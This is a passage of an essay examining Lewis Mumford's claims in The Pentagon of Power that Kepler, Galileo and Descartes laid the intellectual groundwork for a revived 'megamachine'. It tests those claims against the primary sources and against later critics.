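# Lewis Mumford's critique of the mechanical world picture: Kepler, Galileo, Descartes and Bacon

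## The argument of the book, and Kepler as its first case

Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) was an American historian and critic who wrote about cities, architecture, literature and technology. His largest late work, *The Myth of the Machine*, came out in two volumes, *Technics and Human Development* (1967) and *The Pentagon of Power* (1970). In it, Mumford argued that the modern world of mass production, bureaucracy and nuclear weapons revives a giant machine that the kings of Egypt and Mesopotamia built out of people some five thousand years ago. He held that Western Europe began to rebuild this machine in the sixteenth century. The second volume tells the story of the rebuilding and gives a large part in it to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, the physicist Galileo Galilei, the philosopher René Descartes and the English statesman Francis Bacon.

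Mumford used the word "megamachine" for a large society organised to work as one machine, with people as its parts. He meant "machine" literally. In his 1966 article *The First Megamachine*, he applied the engineer Franz Reuleaux's definition of a machine (resistant parts, each with its own function, which transmit motion and do work under human control) to the gangs who built the pyramids. He estimated that they numbered 100,000 men and supplied about 10,000 horsepower. Egyptologists now tend to put the workforce at perhaps a quarter of that, but his point was more about organisation than numbers. Men with stone and copper tools built the Great Pyramid so exactly that the sides of its base differ by only 7.9 inches.

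Only belief held this machine together. Mumford wrote that it worked only as long as everybody took the king's command to be beyond challenge, and that its parts scattered when that belief failed. His book about power spends so many pages on astronomers and philosophers because, if a megamachine runs on belief, reviving it required a new belief.

The new belief served the modern power system, which gives the second volume of Mumford's *The Myth of the Machine* (1970) its title, *The Pentagon of Power*. The pentagon is his term for the system's five mutually reinforcing elements: political organisation, physical power, productivity, profit and publicity. In this volume, the modern megamachine relies less on physical punishment than the Egyptian one did and more on "rewards, or seeming rewards". It also has less and less use for its human parts, as Loeb points out in *From Megatechnic Bribe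 to Megatechnic Blackmail*. Loeb locates the account of the megamachine's sixteenth-century revival on pages 28 to 50, about two hundred pages before Mumford describes its complete modern form. Mumford uses the early chapters to explain how people could again conceive of an institution that had lapsed for centuries.

### Two pictures of the world

Mumford used the term "mechanical world picture" for the view that only measurable matter in motion is fully real and that the machine is the model for everything else. He contrasted it with an organic world picture, which starts from living things and their history, purposes and inner life. He took the organic picture from the Scottish thinker Patrick Geddes, whose ideas he encountered in 1914, and from American writers such as Emerson and Whitman.

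Geselbracht, in *Recovering the New World Dream*, uses time to illustrate the contrast. Clock time is a series of separate, identical instants, while organic time accumulates as an organism carries its past with it and acts towards a future. Mumford concluded that life is purposive throughout, and therefore preferred Lamarck's theory of evolution to Darwin's. Biologists have favoured Darwin's, which weakens Mumford's alternative to the mechanical picture but does not prove that the mechanical picture is complete.

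His case against seventeenth-century science has three steps:

1. A method leaves things out. The physicist attends to what he can measure and sets aside the rest, such as colour, taste and smell.
2. People take the method for a full account of reality. What the physicist set aside for convenience now counts as less real, and a living body starts to look like one more machine.
3. A society then values only what the method can register. It organises research, work and government around quantities, and neglects whatever has no number.

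The second step persuaded even an unfriendly reviewer, a historian writing in The New York Review of Books in November 1970, who agreed that scientists had come to treat quantitative knowledge as "in some sense more real when it is only more manageable". Swer (2004), in *Technics and (para)praxis*, fairly summarizes what Mumford meant by the third step, describing a society that disparages the emotional, the organic and the spiritual, prizes the calculable, and builds its cities and tools accordingly.

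These claims differ in kind. Leaving things out is harmless in itself, since every map does it. We can settle from a thinker's writings whether he mistook the map for the country. But quotations from Kepler or Descartes cannot establish what a whole society came to value, or why. On this point the reviewer in The New York Review of Books was scathing, arguing that Mumford blamed the defects of orthodox science and the pride of scientists for a crisis whose causes and remedies are social and political. The reviewer also called it historical nonsense to say that humanity took a wrong intellectual turn around 1600, since no pre-industrial society had ever shown signs of abolishing famine or early death on a large scale.

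Swer defends Mumford by arguing that he meant his account as a diagnosis modelled on psychoanalysis, not as history "proper". On this reading, a society in crisis has to face its collective past as a neurotic patient faces a childhood. This fits a 1972 remark, quoted by Halton in *A Brief Biography of Lewis Mumford*, in which Mumford describes his major books as attempts to understand "the repeated miscarriages of mind" behind the failures of civilisations. But a diagnosis depends on the case history, and Mumford's would rest on a false one if Kepler did not hold the views his argument requires.

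Mumford had told much of this story before, and more optimistically, in *Technics and Civilization* (1934). That book's account of the most recent stage of technology, the "neotechnic phase", has sections on "The Influence of Biology" and "From Destruction to Conservation", according to the contents list at Barnes & Noble. The machine age seemed to be becoming less brutal. By 1959 Mumford was calling the book "something of a museum piece". He had assumed, "quite mistakenly", that faith in the religion of the machine was weakening. Loeb describes the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine* as something of a rewriting of the earlier book without its optimism, and names two events that darkened Mumford's outlook: the death of his son Geddes on the Italian front in 1944 and the atomic bombs of 1945. On this account, Mumford took a darker view of the past because he had changed his mind about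 the present, not because he had discovered anything new about the seventeenth century.

### The return of the Sun God

*Return of the Sun God*, a post on the blog The Charnel-House, reprints a passage by Mumford and dates it to March 1966. In it, Mumford wrote that power, speed, standardisation and "above all control" had become the passwords of Western society, and that the new megamachine lacked only the birth of the Sun God. Kepler, Nicolaus Copernicus and the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe then attended "as accoucheurs" (midwives). In the 1970 volume, Mumford called the Sun God "the symbol of centralized power" and wrote that it became the model of perfection for all human institutions.

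The idea comes from his account of Egypt. Star-watching and calendar-making flourished there with the cult of the sun, and they supported the king's rule, because no king could act safely without priests who knew the heavens. Like the sun, the king also exerted force at a distance, in his case through scribes and messengers. Mumford closed the 1966 article by forecasting that after five thousand years "the divine king would appear again in a new form". Early modern Europe supplies the other half of the parallel. Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the cosmos in 1543. Over the next century and a half, several European kings drew power towards a single court, and Louis XIV of France took the sun as his emblem. Mumford extended the comparison to his own day, calling the computer "the Eye of the reinstated Sun God" in a phrase that Loeb quotes.

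Did the astronomy help the monarchy along, or do the two merely look alike? Mumford did not invent the solar piety. Copernicus described the sun as sitting on a royal throne and governing the planets. Kepler went further at the end of *The Harmony of the World* (1619), where he placed the court and palace of the whole kingdom of nature in the sun. In the same chapter, of which Sacred Texts has the English, he admired a hymn to the sun by the pagan philosopher Proclus as "filled full with venerable mysteries". (He took the hymn to be addressing the Christian God, who "has placed His tabernacle in the sun", so this is not sun worship.)

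But in all of this the astronomers borrow the language of kingship, while Mumford's argument requires the new cosmos to have given authority to the new state. The royal language is also far older than Copernicus. Cicero called the sun the leader and ruler of the other lights in a universe with the Earth at its centre, and the pharaohs of Mumford's own first volume had a solar kingship without a sun-centred astronomy.

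The particulars do not help Mumford much either. Tycho, one of the three midwives, kept the Earth motionless at the centre and made the sun circle it. The Dutch Republic, which had no king, was one of the first places to welcome Copernican astronomy. Kepler's employer, the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II, presided over about the least centralised monarchy in Europe and was losing his lands to his brother Matthias while Kepler worked in Prague. Rudolf did pay for astronomy, and Kepler named his planetary tables after him, but rulers and astronomers had been just as closely allied under Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. To show the link, Mumford would need ministers, jurists or court preachers who used Copernican astronomy to argue for royal power. Without them, he has a striking analogy that only suggests a connection.

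### Clock and choir

Kepler (1571–1630) worked out from Tycho's observations of Mars that planets move in ellipses, the first of his three laws of planetary motion. Two of his letters seem at first to be strong evidence for Mumford's argument.

In 1597 Kepler wrote to his old teacher Michael Maestlin that God made the human mind for quantities, as he made the eye for colour and the ear for sound, and that the mind understands a thing better the nearer it comes to pure quantity. This could be read as a summary of the mechanical world picture. On 10 February 1605 he told the Bavarian chancellor Herwart von Hohenburg that he wanted to show that the heavenly machine is like a clock, not a divine living being. He thought that one simple magnetic force produces nearly all its motions, as a single weight drives a clock.

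Kepler meant this as a physical theory of bodies and forces, although it is wrong. *The New Science*, a survey of Kepler, Galileo and the French friar Marin Mersenne, describes how Kepler later gave the planet magnetic properties too, to explain why it moves nearer to the sun and away again. In the same account, "the mingling of the planet's body and the sun's power" forces the planet into an orbit tilted relative to the Earth's.

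Yet in the same year, 1605, Kepler wrote to a friend in London that he wished God would "set me free from astronomy" so that he could get on with his work on the harmony of the world. Physics Today's *Johannes Kepler's pursuit of harmony* takes the letter as a sign that he did not regard astronomy as his highest calling. By harmony he meant exact musical intervals. Seen from the sun, Saturn moves through 106 seconds of arc a day at its slowest and 135 at its fastest. If the first number is changed to 108, the ratio is 4:5, a major third. According to First Things' *Tuning the Sky*, Jupiter's fastest motion and Mars's slowest yield a minor third, and Earth and Venus yield a minor sixth.

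Kepler was interested in the ratio 4:5 because it is a consonance, which listeners find beautiful, and because he believed that God had composed with it. In a passage quoted in lecture slides from NYU, he says that God "began to play the game of signatures" and signed his likeness on the world. Kepler measured Saturn in order to find a major third, so he had not set value aside for the sake of measurement. One could object that he was turning even music into mathematics, since he traced the consonances back to geometry and nobody hears the planets. That objection has some merit, but treating music as mathematics is very different from claiming that beauty is unreal.

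Kepler's belief in souls is a still greater difficulty for Mumford. In his first book, of 1596, Kepler had a soul in the sun drive the planets. When he reissued the book in 1621, he added a note telling readers to put "force" where he had written "soul". He had concluded that the driving power must be something bodily because it weakens with distance, as light does. The note is strong evidence of a shift toward mechanical explanation, but Kepler did not give up souls altogether. He explained the sun's rotation partly by a soul, and in *The Harmony of the World*, published only two years before the note, he gave the Earth a soul that senses the angles between the planets and responds by changing the weather. This was the basis of his astrology, which he wanted to reform rather than abolish. Astronomy (2025) lists casting horoscopes among his many activities.

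Whether Kepler's world picture was mechanical depends on what "mechanical" means. The Dutch historian E. J. Dijksterhuis, in *The Mechanization of the World Picture* (1950), used the word narrowly, for a "description of nature with the aid of the mathematical concepts of classical mechanics", as Holton quotes him in a review of the book. This definition covers how one describes nature and leaves open what nature is, so Kepler's search for the physical causes of planetary motion makes him a pioneer, whatever he believed about souls. Mumford meant a doctrine about what is real, and Kepler's universe, with its purposes, its music and its sensitive Earth, is arguably closer to the organic world picture than to the mechanical one. The clock letter therefore supports Mumford's reading of Kepler's method, but not of what Kepler thought was real.

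### The *Somnium*

Kepler's *Somnium*, or "Dream", is a story of about twenty pages with 223 footnotes. It began as a student dissertation of 1593 on how the heavens would look to someone standing on the moon. The authorities at the University of Tübingen refused to allow a debate on it, and Kepler later turned it into fiction. Lehigh University's *Kepler's Dream* dates the story to 1608, while Christianson (1976), in *Kepler's Somnium*, dates the writing to the summer of 1609. The story opens in 1608, which may explain the earlier date. Kepler added the notes in the 1620s, and his son Ludwig published the story and notes together in 1634, four years after Kepler's death.

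In Bellinson's account, the narrator has been reading Bohemian legends because the quarrel between Rudolf and Matthias has made him curious about historical parallels. He falls asleep and dreams of a young Icelander named Duracotus, whose mother, Fiolxhilde, sells herbs in magic bags to sailors. When Duracotus cuts a bag open, she is so angry that she sells him to the ship's captain in its place. He ends up on Tycho's island, where he studies astronomy for five years. When he comes home, his mother reveals that she has a teacher of her own, a spirit from the moon, which the spirits call Levania. She summons the spirit, mother and son cover their heads with a blanket, and it explains the passage to the moon.

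The journey is fifty thousand German miles and takes four hours. The start hits the traveller like a gunpowder blast, so the spirits drug him beforehand and arrange his limbs to keep the shock from tearing him apart. They hold damp sponges to his face against the cold, thin air. Further on, his body curls up like a spider and carries on almost by itself. The party must cross during an eclipse, inside the Earth's shadow, to escape the sun. The Earth is always visible from one half of Levania and never from the other. Nautilus' *Did This 17th Century Novel Presage the Coming Artemis II Observations?* describes a night on the dark side that lasts "15 or 16 of our days" amid ice and fierce winds, followed by unbearable heat. Huge, short-lived creatures, many of them like serpents, wander in crowds and hide from the sun in caves and deep water. Then wind and rain wake the dreamer, who finds his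 head under the pillow.

Mumford admired Kepler's story of a moon voyage for "the audacity of the concept", a phrase Christianson cites from page 46 of *The Pentagon of Power*, in the pages on the megamachine's revival. In 1966 Mumford had traced the dream of flight to the Sumerian tale of Etana, who rides an eagle, and had called rocket-building the modern equivalent of building pyramids. In 1970 he wrote that the "effective materialization of archaic dreams" is what is new about the modern megamachine. Kepler's story falls between Etana and the rocket because it is a fantasy with some of the physics already worked out.

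This is sound as a claim about space flight. Christianson thinks Kepler believed the trip possible in principle, and Vatican Observatory's *Kepler and the Dream* compares the sponges and the careful packing of limbs to the plausible inventions of a modern science fiction writer. Kepler's open letter to Galileo of 1610, which is not fiction, is better evidence for Mumford than the *Somnium*. In it, Kepler predicted that people would be willing to brave the void once someone built ships and sails fit for the heavens.

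In the story, spirits carry the travellers and nobody builds anything. The spirits prefer "dried-up old women" with experience of riding he-goats at night. The joke hurt Kepler badly, because gossips took Fiolxhilde for his own mother, who later spent part of a five-year witchcraft case in prison. Most of the text describes astronomy as an observer on the moon would see it, to show how people can ride on a moving world without feeling it move. Christianson adds that the dream was a disguise to keep followers of Aristotle quiet. That seems doubtful, since Kepler had openly defended Copernicus all his life, as a reviewer of another edition of the story pointed out in The New York Review of Books.

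Levania has no ruler either, though Kepler considered giving it a government. In 1623 he wrote to his friend Matthias Bernegger that since the Italian friar Tommaso Campanella had written a *City of the Sun*, he might write a "City of the Moon" and mock the brutality of the age from a safe distance. He decided against it: "let us leave the vicissitudes of politics alone". In Campanella's imaginary city, a priest with the title Sun has supreme power over everything. In old age, as a refugee in Paris, Campanella wrote a poem on the birth of the future Louis XIV, predicting that the child would bring such a city about. He is therefore a better starting point than Kepler for connecting the sun with absolute monarchy in the seventeenth century.

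## Galileo's "crime": leaving out subjective experience

Galileo Galilei (1564–1642) supports Mumford's case much better than Kepler does. Kepler's universe still had music and souls in it, but Galileo wrote in *The Assayer* (1623) that colours, tastes and smells are only names as far as objects are concerned.

The book is a polemic about comets, aimed at the Jesuit astronomer Orazio Grassi. Galileo discusses heat in it because Grassi had defended the old view that motion warms things. Galileo was willing to agree in a sense, but first he wanted to settle what heat is. He suspected that most people wrongly take heat for a property that resides in the hot object.

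### The hand and the statue

Galileo wrote that whenever he conceived of a body, he had to think of it as having a boundary and a shape, as being somewhere at some time, as moving or at rest, as touching another body or not, and as one, few or many. He could not separate it from these properties "by any stretch of my imagination". But he did not have to think of it as white or red, bitter or sweet, noisy or silent, and he doubted that reason would ever have arrived at such qualities without the senses. He concluded that they are "no more than mere names" as far as the object is concerned. They exist only in the "sensitive body" of a living creature and would disappear if the creature were removed.

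Galileo then gives an example, which Piccolino and Wade (2014) quote at length in *Galileo's Visions*. He moves his hand over a marble statue and then over a living man. The hand moves and touches in the same way both times, but the man feels tickled when it reaches his armpit or the soles of his feet, and a feather near the nose is almost unbearable. Nobody would say the hand has a power of tickling in addition to its power to move and touch. Galileo thought that tastes, smells and colours might be like the tickling. He wrote that outside bodies need only "sizes, shapes, numbers, and slow or fast movements" to excite tastes, smells and sounds in us. He described heat as a multitude of tiny particles that enter the body and feel pleasant or painful depending on their number and speed. He claimed to understand "but a trifle" about sight and passed over it.

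Philosophers later called shape, number and motion "primary" qualities and colour, taste and smell "secondary". Piccolino and Wade credit the modern use of these labels to John Locke. They point out that most medieval philosophers had used "primary" for hot, cold, wet and dry, so the modern use moved heat from the primary qualities to the secondary ones.

Neither argument proves the point. The first shows only that colour is no part of the bare idea of a body. One can also conceive of a stone without magnetism, and lodestones are magnetic all the same. The tickling example is more persuasive, but nobody ever thought that the tickle was in the feather, while nearly everybody thought that the red was in the tomato. Whether the two are alike is the very thing in dispute. A working account of how particles produce colours and tastes might have settled it, and Galileo had only guesses. (Some were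 good guesses. Heat did turn out to be a motion of particles, though not of special fiery ones.)

Galileo stood to gain a complete physics. Everything on his list of real properties is a quantity that geometry can handle. In his law of fall, for example, distance grows as the square of the time, so a body that falls one unit in the first interval has fallen four units after two intervals and nine after three. To test this, he rolled a bronze ball down a groove, and he needed to measure distances and times but not the colour of the bronze. If colour and warmth are also effects of moving particles, the same kind of mathematics can in principle describe the whole physical world.

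The law of fall does not depend on Galileo's doctrine that qualities such as colour are "mere names". He had the law more than ten years before *The Assayer*, and Archimedes had worked out the mathematics of levers and floating bodies without any theory of colour. One can calculate how a ball rolls by ignoring its colour, without accepting the doctrine, which was a guess about everything that physics had not yet explained.

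### The charge and where it came from

Mumford accuses Galileo of exchanging the whole of human experience for the small part of it that can be measured. He considers this, rather than any offence against the Church, to be Galileo's real crime.

Mumford accepted that Galileo intended no such thing and was a man of wide culture. Galileo played the lute, lectured on the dimensions of Dante's hell and wrote rude notes on the poet Tasso. According to Swer, Mumford also praised the new science for its insight into physical processes, its objectivity and its practice of putting new claims to a common test. But he complained, on page 68 of *The Pentagon of Power*, that these gains brought a loss of knowledge about the subjective and qualitative side of life. He had held since 1934 that science is a secondary kind of knowledge, an abstraction from what people experience firsthand.

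"Crime" is an odd word for harm that Galileo did not intend. It sounds more like negligence, or like damage that his successors did with his methods, in which case we need evidence about those successors.

The charge was not new either. The American philosopher E. A. Burtt had made most of it in *The Metaphysical Foundations of Modern Physical Science* (1924), where he described how the new physics left people with "a world hard, cold, colourless, silent, and dead". Chatzigeorgiou (2020), in *How the mind-world problem shaped the history of science*, connects Burtt's history with the puzzle of how a mind fits into such a world. In 1925, the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead published *Science and the Modern World*, in which he called the error the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", meaning the mistake of treating an abstraction as the concrete thing. Mumford makes the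 same diagnosis in the second step of his case against the seventeenth century.

Mumford certainly knew Whitehead's work, which anticipated his contrast with the Church. Whitehead thought that Galileo had suffered only honourable detention and "a mild reproof", and that the quiet change in outlook mattered far more than the persecution. Mumford's argument resembles Burtt's just as closely, but that does not show that he took it from Burtt.

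Mumford may have taken the word "crime" from the historian Giorgio de Santillana's *The Crime of Galileo* (1955), which retells the events that led to the trial of 1633, at which the Inquisition forced Galileo to renounce the motion of the Earth. Time's *Books* column reported de Santillana's view that rationalist prejudice and clerical polemics had distorted the popular image of the trial for three centuries. According to a January 1969 review in The New York Review of Books, he argued that the injunction of 1616, on which the prosecution relied, was a forgery, and later said that he had pinned the guilt on a few minor officials. His title is therefore ironic, since he held the accusers guilty. Mumford turned the accusation back on Galileo. This reads like a reply to de Santillana, but the trial was famous enough to suggest the word by itself.

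The same reviewer made a stranger guess about the trial, that Pope Urban VIII may have come to see Campanella and Galileo as confederates who gave the sun a dangerous importance. Urban believed in astrology, and he had almost certainly performed magical rites against eclipses with Campanella, who hoped for a universal Catholic monarchy under the sign of the sun. If the guess is right, somebody at the time did connect the new astronomy with solar monarchy, as Mumford's story of the Sun God requires, but the connection helped to ruin Galileo.

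Mumford contrasts an offence against the Church with an offence against experience, but the two also overlapped. In 1626 the Jesuit Grassi replied to *The Assayer* and attacked its passage on "mere names". Catholic doctrine held that the colour and taste of the bread remain after the priest has consecrated it, although the bread itself does not. Grassi asked why God would need a miracle to preserve a mere name. The historian Pietro Redondi argued in 1983 that this objection was the hidden reason for Galileo's trial. Most historians disagree, but Grassi had accused Galileo of taking the reality out of taste and colour more than three centuries before Mumford made a similar objection in *The Pentagon of Power*.

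### Leaving out and denying

A physicist who ignores a ball's colour while timing it makes no claim about colour. Saying that the colour belongs to the observer rather than the ball is a different position, and so is denying that colour exists or matters. Galileo ignored colour when he studied motion, and in *The Assayer* he moved it from the object to the perceiver. He did not deny it, just as he accepted that the man in his tickling example really feels the tickle.

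Mumford's charge requires something closer to a denial that subjective experience is real. In a passage that a reader quotes on Goodreads' *The Pentagon of Power Quotes*, he attacks a technology that "denies reality to the subjective life". Locating a quality in the perceiver does not deny its reality. Pain, for example, is in the person pricked rather than in the thorn, and nobody takes it less seriously for that reason. Galileo's view would support Mumford's charge only if he had also claimed that whatever exists only in living creatures is inferior, which he did not.

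Galileo called shape and motion "real attributes" and gave colours "no more solid existence" than a tickle. This is a claim about what bodies are really like, not just a convenient method, and to that extent Mumford read him correctly. But Mumford treated this claim about bodies as a judgement about experience.

Galileo's list was nearly the same as Aristotle's list of "common sensibles", the things that more than one sense can perceive, which were movement, rest, number, figure and magnitude. But Aristotle put more trust in the qualities that only one sense perceives, such as colour, sound and flavour, because he thought that a sense cannot err about them. In his example, you may be wrong that the white shape in the distance is the son of Diares, but not that it is white. Galileo thought that these perceptions tell us the least about the object.

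This also counts against an explanation that Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, gave in an unpublished 1973 reply to Mumford. In the extracts printed in McLuhan's New Sciences' *McLuhan on Mumford 1* (2025), he complains that Mumford had no idea what made quantified science possible, and says it was possible because people had isolated sight from the other senses. But Galileo excluded colour, the one thing that only sight can give us, along with smells, and kept properties that a blind man could check with a ruler.

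The doctrine was not modern either. Aristotle argued against earlier philosophers who, he said, thought there was "nothing white or black apart from vision". One of them was Democritus, who taught that the world consists of atoms and empty space. In a surviving fragment he has the senses reproach the mind for taking its evidence from them and then trying to overthrow them. Democritus had thus made Mumford's point about science as a secondary kind of knowledge around 400 BC. Yet the doctrine did not produce a megamachine in Greece. Mumford could have answered this, since on Swer's account he thought the modern megamachine arose where mechanistic science and capitalism converged. But in that case, capitalism may have been the main cause.

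Historians have disagreed about how sharp the break was. Alexandre Koyré, in *The Origins of Modern Science* (1956), held that the change from a qualitative to a quantitative approach was a difference in kind. A. C. Crombie, who traced experimental science back to the thirteenth century, saw a difference in degree. Mumford's charge against Galileo depends on Koyré's view, because if the change was gradual, it can't be blamed on what anyone did at a particular moment.

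Lefevre's *Galileo Engineer* gives Mumford more mixed support. It argues, against Koyré, that Galileo's science had close ties to practical mechanics. If so, the mechanical world picture does owe something to real machines, as Mumford thought. But then those machines came before the picture and can't have resulted from it.

Mumford's critique is better supported on what happened to the study of the senses. Piccolino and Wade think that later scientists treated only the primary qualities as a proper subject for research, and that this helps to explain why work on sensation fell about two centuries behind physics. But they blame a "supposedly" Galilean idea of science. In his first letter on sunspots, Galileo himself wrote of tuning a few pipes in the "discordant organ of our philosophy", and they believe the theory of sensation was one of the main pipes he had in mind.

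### Philip Goff's version

The British philosopher Philip Goff makes a related charge against Galileo in Scientific American's *Galileo's Big Mistake*. He argues that Galileo wanted to describe the physical world entirely in mathematics and had to remove qualities from it first, because no equation can capture the spicy taste of paprika. So Galileo placed the taste in the eater's consciousness, and placed consciousness outside science. Goff concludes that the success of physics gives us no reason to expect a physical explanation of consciousness, since physics succeeded by leaving consciousness out. Brain scientists can find out which brain states go with which experiences, but in his view they cannot explain why. He wants a "post-Galilean" science that treats both quantities and felt qualities as data.

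Goff sounds like an ally of Mumford, but he describes Galileo differently. He says Galileo knew what he had left out of physics and never meant it to be a complete description of reality. Goff attributes the mistake of taking the part for the whole to later generations, who forgot this. If Goff is right, Mumford was wrong to blame Galileo for it.

Galileo probably did not draw the line where Goff draws it. He placed tastes and smells in the sensitive *body* and went straight on to offer a physical account of how they arise. Descartes, not Galileo, took the mind out of the physical world altogether. In *Two New Sciences* (1638) Galileo even tried to explain why some musical intervals please us. Two strings tuned a fifth apart vibrate in the ratio 3:2, so their pulses reach the eardrum in a regular pattern. He described the effect as a tickling of the eardrum, like a gentle kiss and a bite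 at once. He was now using a ratio to explain the kind of sensation he had illustrated with a feather fifteen years earlier. Goff could fairly object that a deaf person cannot learn from the ratio what a fifth sounds like.

Goff's critics mostly dispute his conclusion, not his account of Galileo. The physicist Sean Carroll replied in 2021 that we already understand the physics of ordinary matter, including brains, very well. If matter has extra mental properties, either they change how particles behave, which nobody has seen any sign of, or they make no difference to anything people do, including what they say about being conscious. This is a serious problem for Goff's preferred theory that consciousness is a basic feature of all matter. It is less of a problem for his point that we cannot claim to have explained felt qualities with a method that set them aside.

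The philosopher Keith Frankish goes further and denies that such inner qualities exist. In his view, the brain misrepresents its own workings, and we mistake the misrepresentation for real inner qualities. This is the kind of denial Mumford was worried about, but it is a minority view even among philosophers, and it comes from the age of brain science, long after Galileo.

### Two answers from physics

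Harold L. Davis, the editor of AIP's Physics Today, answered Mumford almost at once in a December 1970 editorial, *Are physicists to blame?* He called Mumford's essays in The New Yorker the most sophisticated case yet for blaming science for the environmental damage done by technology. He found "a grain of truth" in the argument. Physicists had been the keenest supporters of a narrow idea of truth, he wrote, and biologists and psychologists had struggled for years to live up to it. But he denied that scientific data have to be quantitative, since Charles Darwin had managed very well without mathematics.

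Davis summarised Mumford's target as the "logical-positivist" view of science introduced by Galileo and Descartes. This label is poor because Ernst Mach, the physicist whom the logical positivists of the 1920s most admired, reversed Galileo's ranking. He built his account of knowledge out of colours, sounds and other sensations, and for most of his life refused to believe in atoms.

The example of Darwin is more damaging to Mumford, because it shows that a science can become very influential without leaving out what can't be quantified. Davis's concession is weaker evidence than it looks, since it rests on an editor's impression of his profession. Still, the historian who reviewed the book harshly in The New York Review of Books also saw the damage in the study of human beings. He thought Mumford's most powerful pages were those on the limits of orthodox scientific methods when applied to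 people, and he complained of researchers who measure the frequency and duration of sexual intercourse instead of studying love.

The best example is from psychology, where in 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson told his colleagues to drop all reference to consciousness so that their field could become an objective natural science. This comes close to Mumford's third step, at least within one profession. But psychologists did not have to ignore consciousness in order to measure, since Gustav Fechner had founded a quantitative science of sensation in 1860 by asking people what they felt.

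Gerald Holton, a physicist and historian of science, was less accommodating. In the 1970s he counted Mumford among the "new Dionysians", along with Theodore Roszak, Charles Reich, R. D. Laing, Norman O. Brown and the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. He argued that these writers distrust or despise ordinary rationality, think the effects of science and technology are mostly evil, and want to make room for private and even mystical knowledge. He contrasted them with the "new Apollonians", philosophers who would confine science to its logic and its finished results. In his view, each group scorns a caricature, and working scientists are caught between them.

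Holton did not argue against Mumford in detail. He used Reich's best-seller *The Greening of America* as his example and objected to its rule that the individual self is the only true reality. He replied that science depends on getting beyond the self, and cited Einstein on the attempt to grasp a reality that does not depend on our observing it.

Holton's objection fits Reich much better than Mumford. McLuhan's New Sciences quotes a line from page 435 of *The Pentagon of Power* that seems to count against Mumford, because it calls our own personal life "the only experience that we concretely have". McLuhan took the sentence for Mumford's, but William James wrote it in the 1890s. James was complaining that science, which ought to be a method, had become a fixed belief that nature is exclusively mechanical. He was talking about where our knowledge starts, and one can agree with him about that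 and still believe in a world that exists without us. Mumford evidently did, since he praised the new science for its objectivity and its shared tests.

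## Descartes: living bodies as automata

Galileo had argued that colours and tastes exist only in the "sensitive body" of a living creature, not in the objects themselves. René Descartes (1596–1650) set out to explain how that body works and concluded that it is a machine.

In *Treatise on the Human Being* (usually called the *Treatise on Man*), Descartes asked his readers to imagine that God makes a statue out of earth, as much like one of us as possible, and puts inside it everything it needs to walk, eat and breathe. He wrote the treatise between 1629 and 1633 and held it back when the Inquisition condemned Galileo. It came out after his death, in Latin in 1662 and in French in 1664. Verbeek, Bos and Nolan (2016), in *Treatise on Man*, call it the main source of his physiology.

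### The fountain keeper

Descartes thought that the body works much like the moving statues in the artificial caves of royal gardens of his time, which were driven by water pressure. In his account, a fire without light burns in the heart and heats the blood, and the liveliest parts of the blood rise to the brain and become "animal spirits". Despite the name, these are purely physical, a sort of very fine wind. They flow through the nerves like water through the pipes of a fountain, and move the limbs by changing the shape of the muscles.

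In Descartes's account, an object that touches a sense organ pulls small threads inside a nerve, and the threads open pores in the brain that let the spirits out. He compares such objects to visitors in a cave with fountains, who set its figures moving by stepping on certain flagstones. A visitor who approaches a bathing Diana makes her hide in the reeds. If he follows her, Neptune threatens him with a trident, and if he turns another way, a sea monster squirts water in his face. The rational soul, once God adds it, is like the man in charge of the fountains, who sits where all the pipes meet and can start, stop or redirect the water.

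Followers of Aristotle had explained growth by a vegetative soul and sensation by a sensitive one. Descartes rejected both souls and thought that digestion, sleep, memory and even imagination follow from the arrangement of the organs, as a clock's movements follow from its counterweights and wheels.

Descartes got many of the details wrong. In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he credited the English physician William Harvey with discovering that blood circulates, but he thought that blood leaves the heart because drops of it swell in the heart's heat, like a liquid that falls into a hot pan. Harvey, a great admirer of Aristotle, had correctly described the heart as a muscle that squeezes the blood out.

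### Two tests

In Part V of the *Discourse*, Descartes wrote that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward form of a monkey from a real monkey. A machine in human form would give itself away in two ways:

1. It could not use language flexibly. One can easily imagine a machine that asks what you want when you touch it in one place and cries out in pain when you touch it in another. But it could not arrange words to answer whatever anybody says to it, as even the dullest human being can.
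2. It would lack general competence. It might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others, because its organs need a particular arrangement for each particular action. Reason is "a universal instrument" that serves in every situation.

Descartes called it "morally impossible" for a machine to contain enough separate arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life. In the language of the time, this meant practically impossible rather than contradictory, so his second test depends on a guess about how much machinery would fit inside a body. Applying both tests to animals, he noted that magpies and parrots can pronounce words but cannot converse, while people born deaf invent signs. He also argued that an animal that beats us at one task shows no more reason than a clock that keeps time better than we can.

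Descartes therefore used the tests to separate people from machines. He held that the rational soul cannot arise from matter and that God has to create it. He was also more certain of the soul than of anything physical, because he could doubt all his beliefs about bodies but not "I think, therefore I am." If the mechanical world picture means that only measurable matter in motion is fully real, Descartes did not hold it. The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie came much closer in *Man a Machine* (1747), where he kept Descartes's view of the body as a machine but rejected the separate soul.

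Mumford seems to have allowed for some of this. *preparing the field of technological absolutism* (2014), a post on the blog Academic Loitering, summarises him as saying that Descartes narrowed his account of man to avoid the anger of the Church, and that this account later became a mistaken model of humans as machines. Descartes was cautious, but he did not invoke the soul only to protect himself. He thought that few errors do more to lead weak minds away from virtue than the belief that animals have souls like ours, because it suggests that we have no more to hope or fear after death than flies and ants.

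### What a clock is for

The same post quotes Mumford's main charge, from page 98 of *The Pentagon of Power*. Mumford writes that Descartes modelled life on machines and traced "absolute order" to "a single unifying mind", and so brought all life, in the end, under central control. He adds that this control was rational only as long as nobody examined "the nature and intentions of the controller".

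His remark about the controller points to a difficulty in using machines to explain life. In a weight-driven clock, the weight turns a wheel, which turns other wheels until a hand goes round the dial once in twelve hours. One can explain every movement without mentioning what anybody wants, but the wheels have the number of teeth they have because a clockmaker wanted to tell the time. If the hand went round in eleven hours, the clock would break no law of physics and would be a bad clock only by the standard of its maker's purpose. Anyone who explains an animal by comparing it to a clock is therefore comparing it to something designed for a purpose, and has not yet shown that animals can be explained without purposes.

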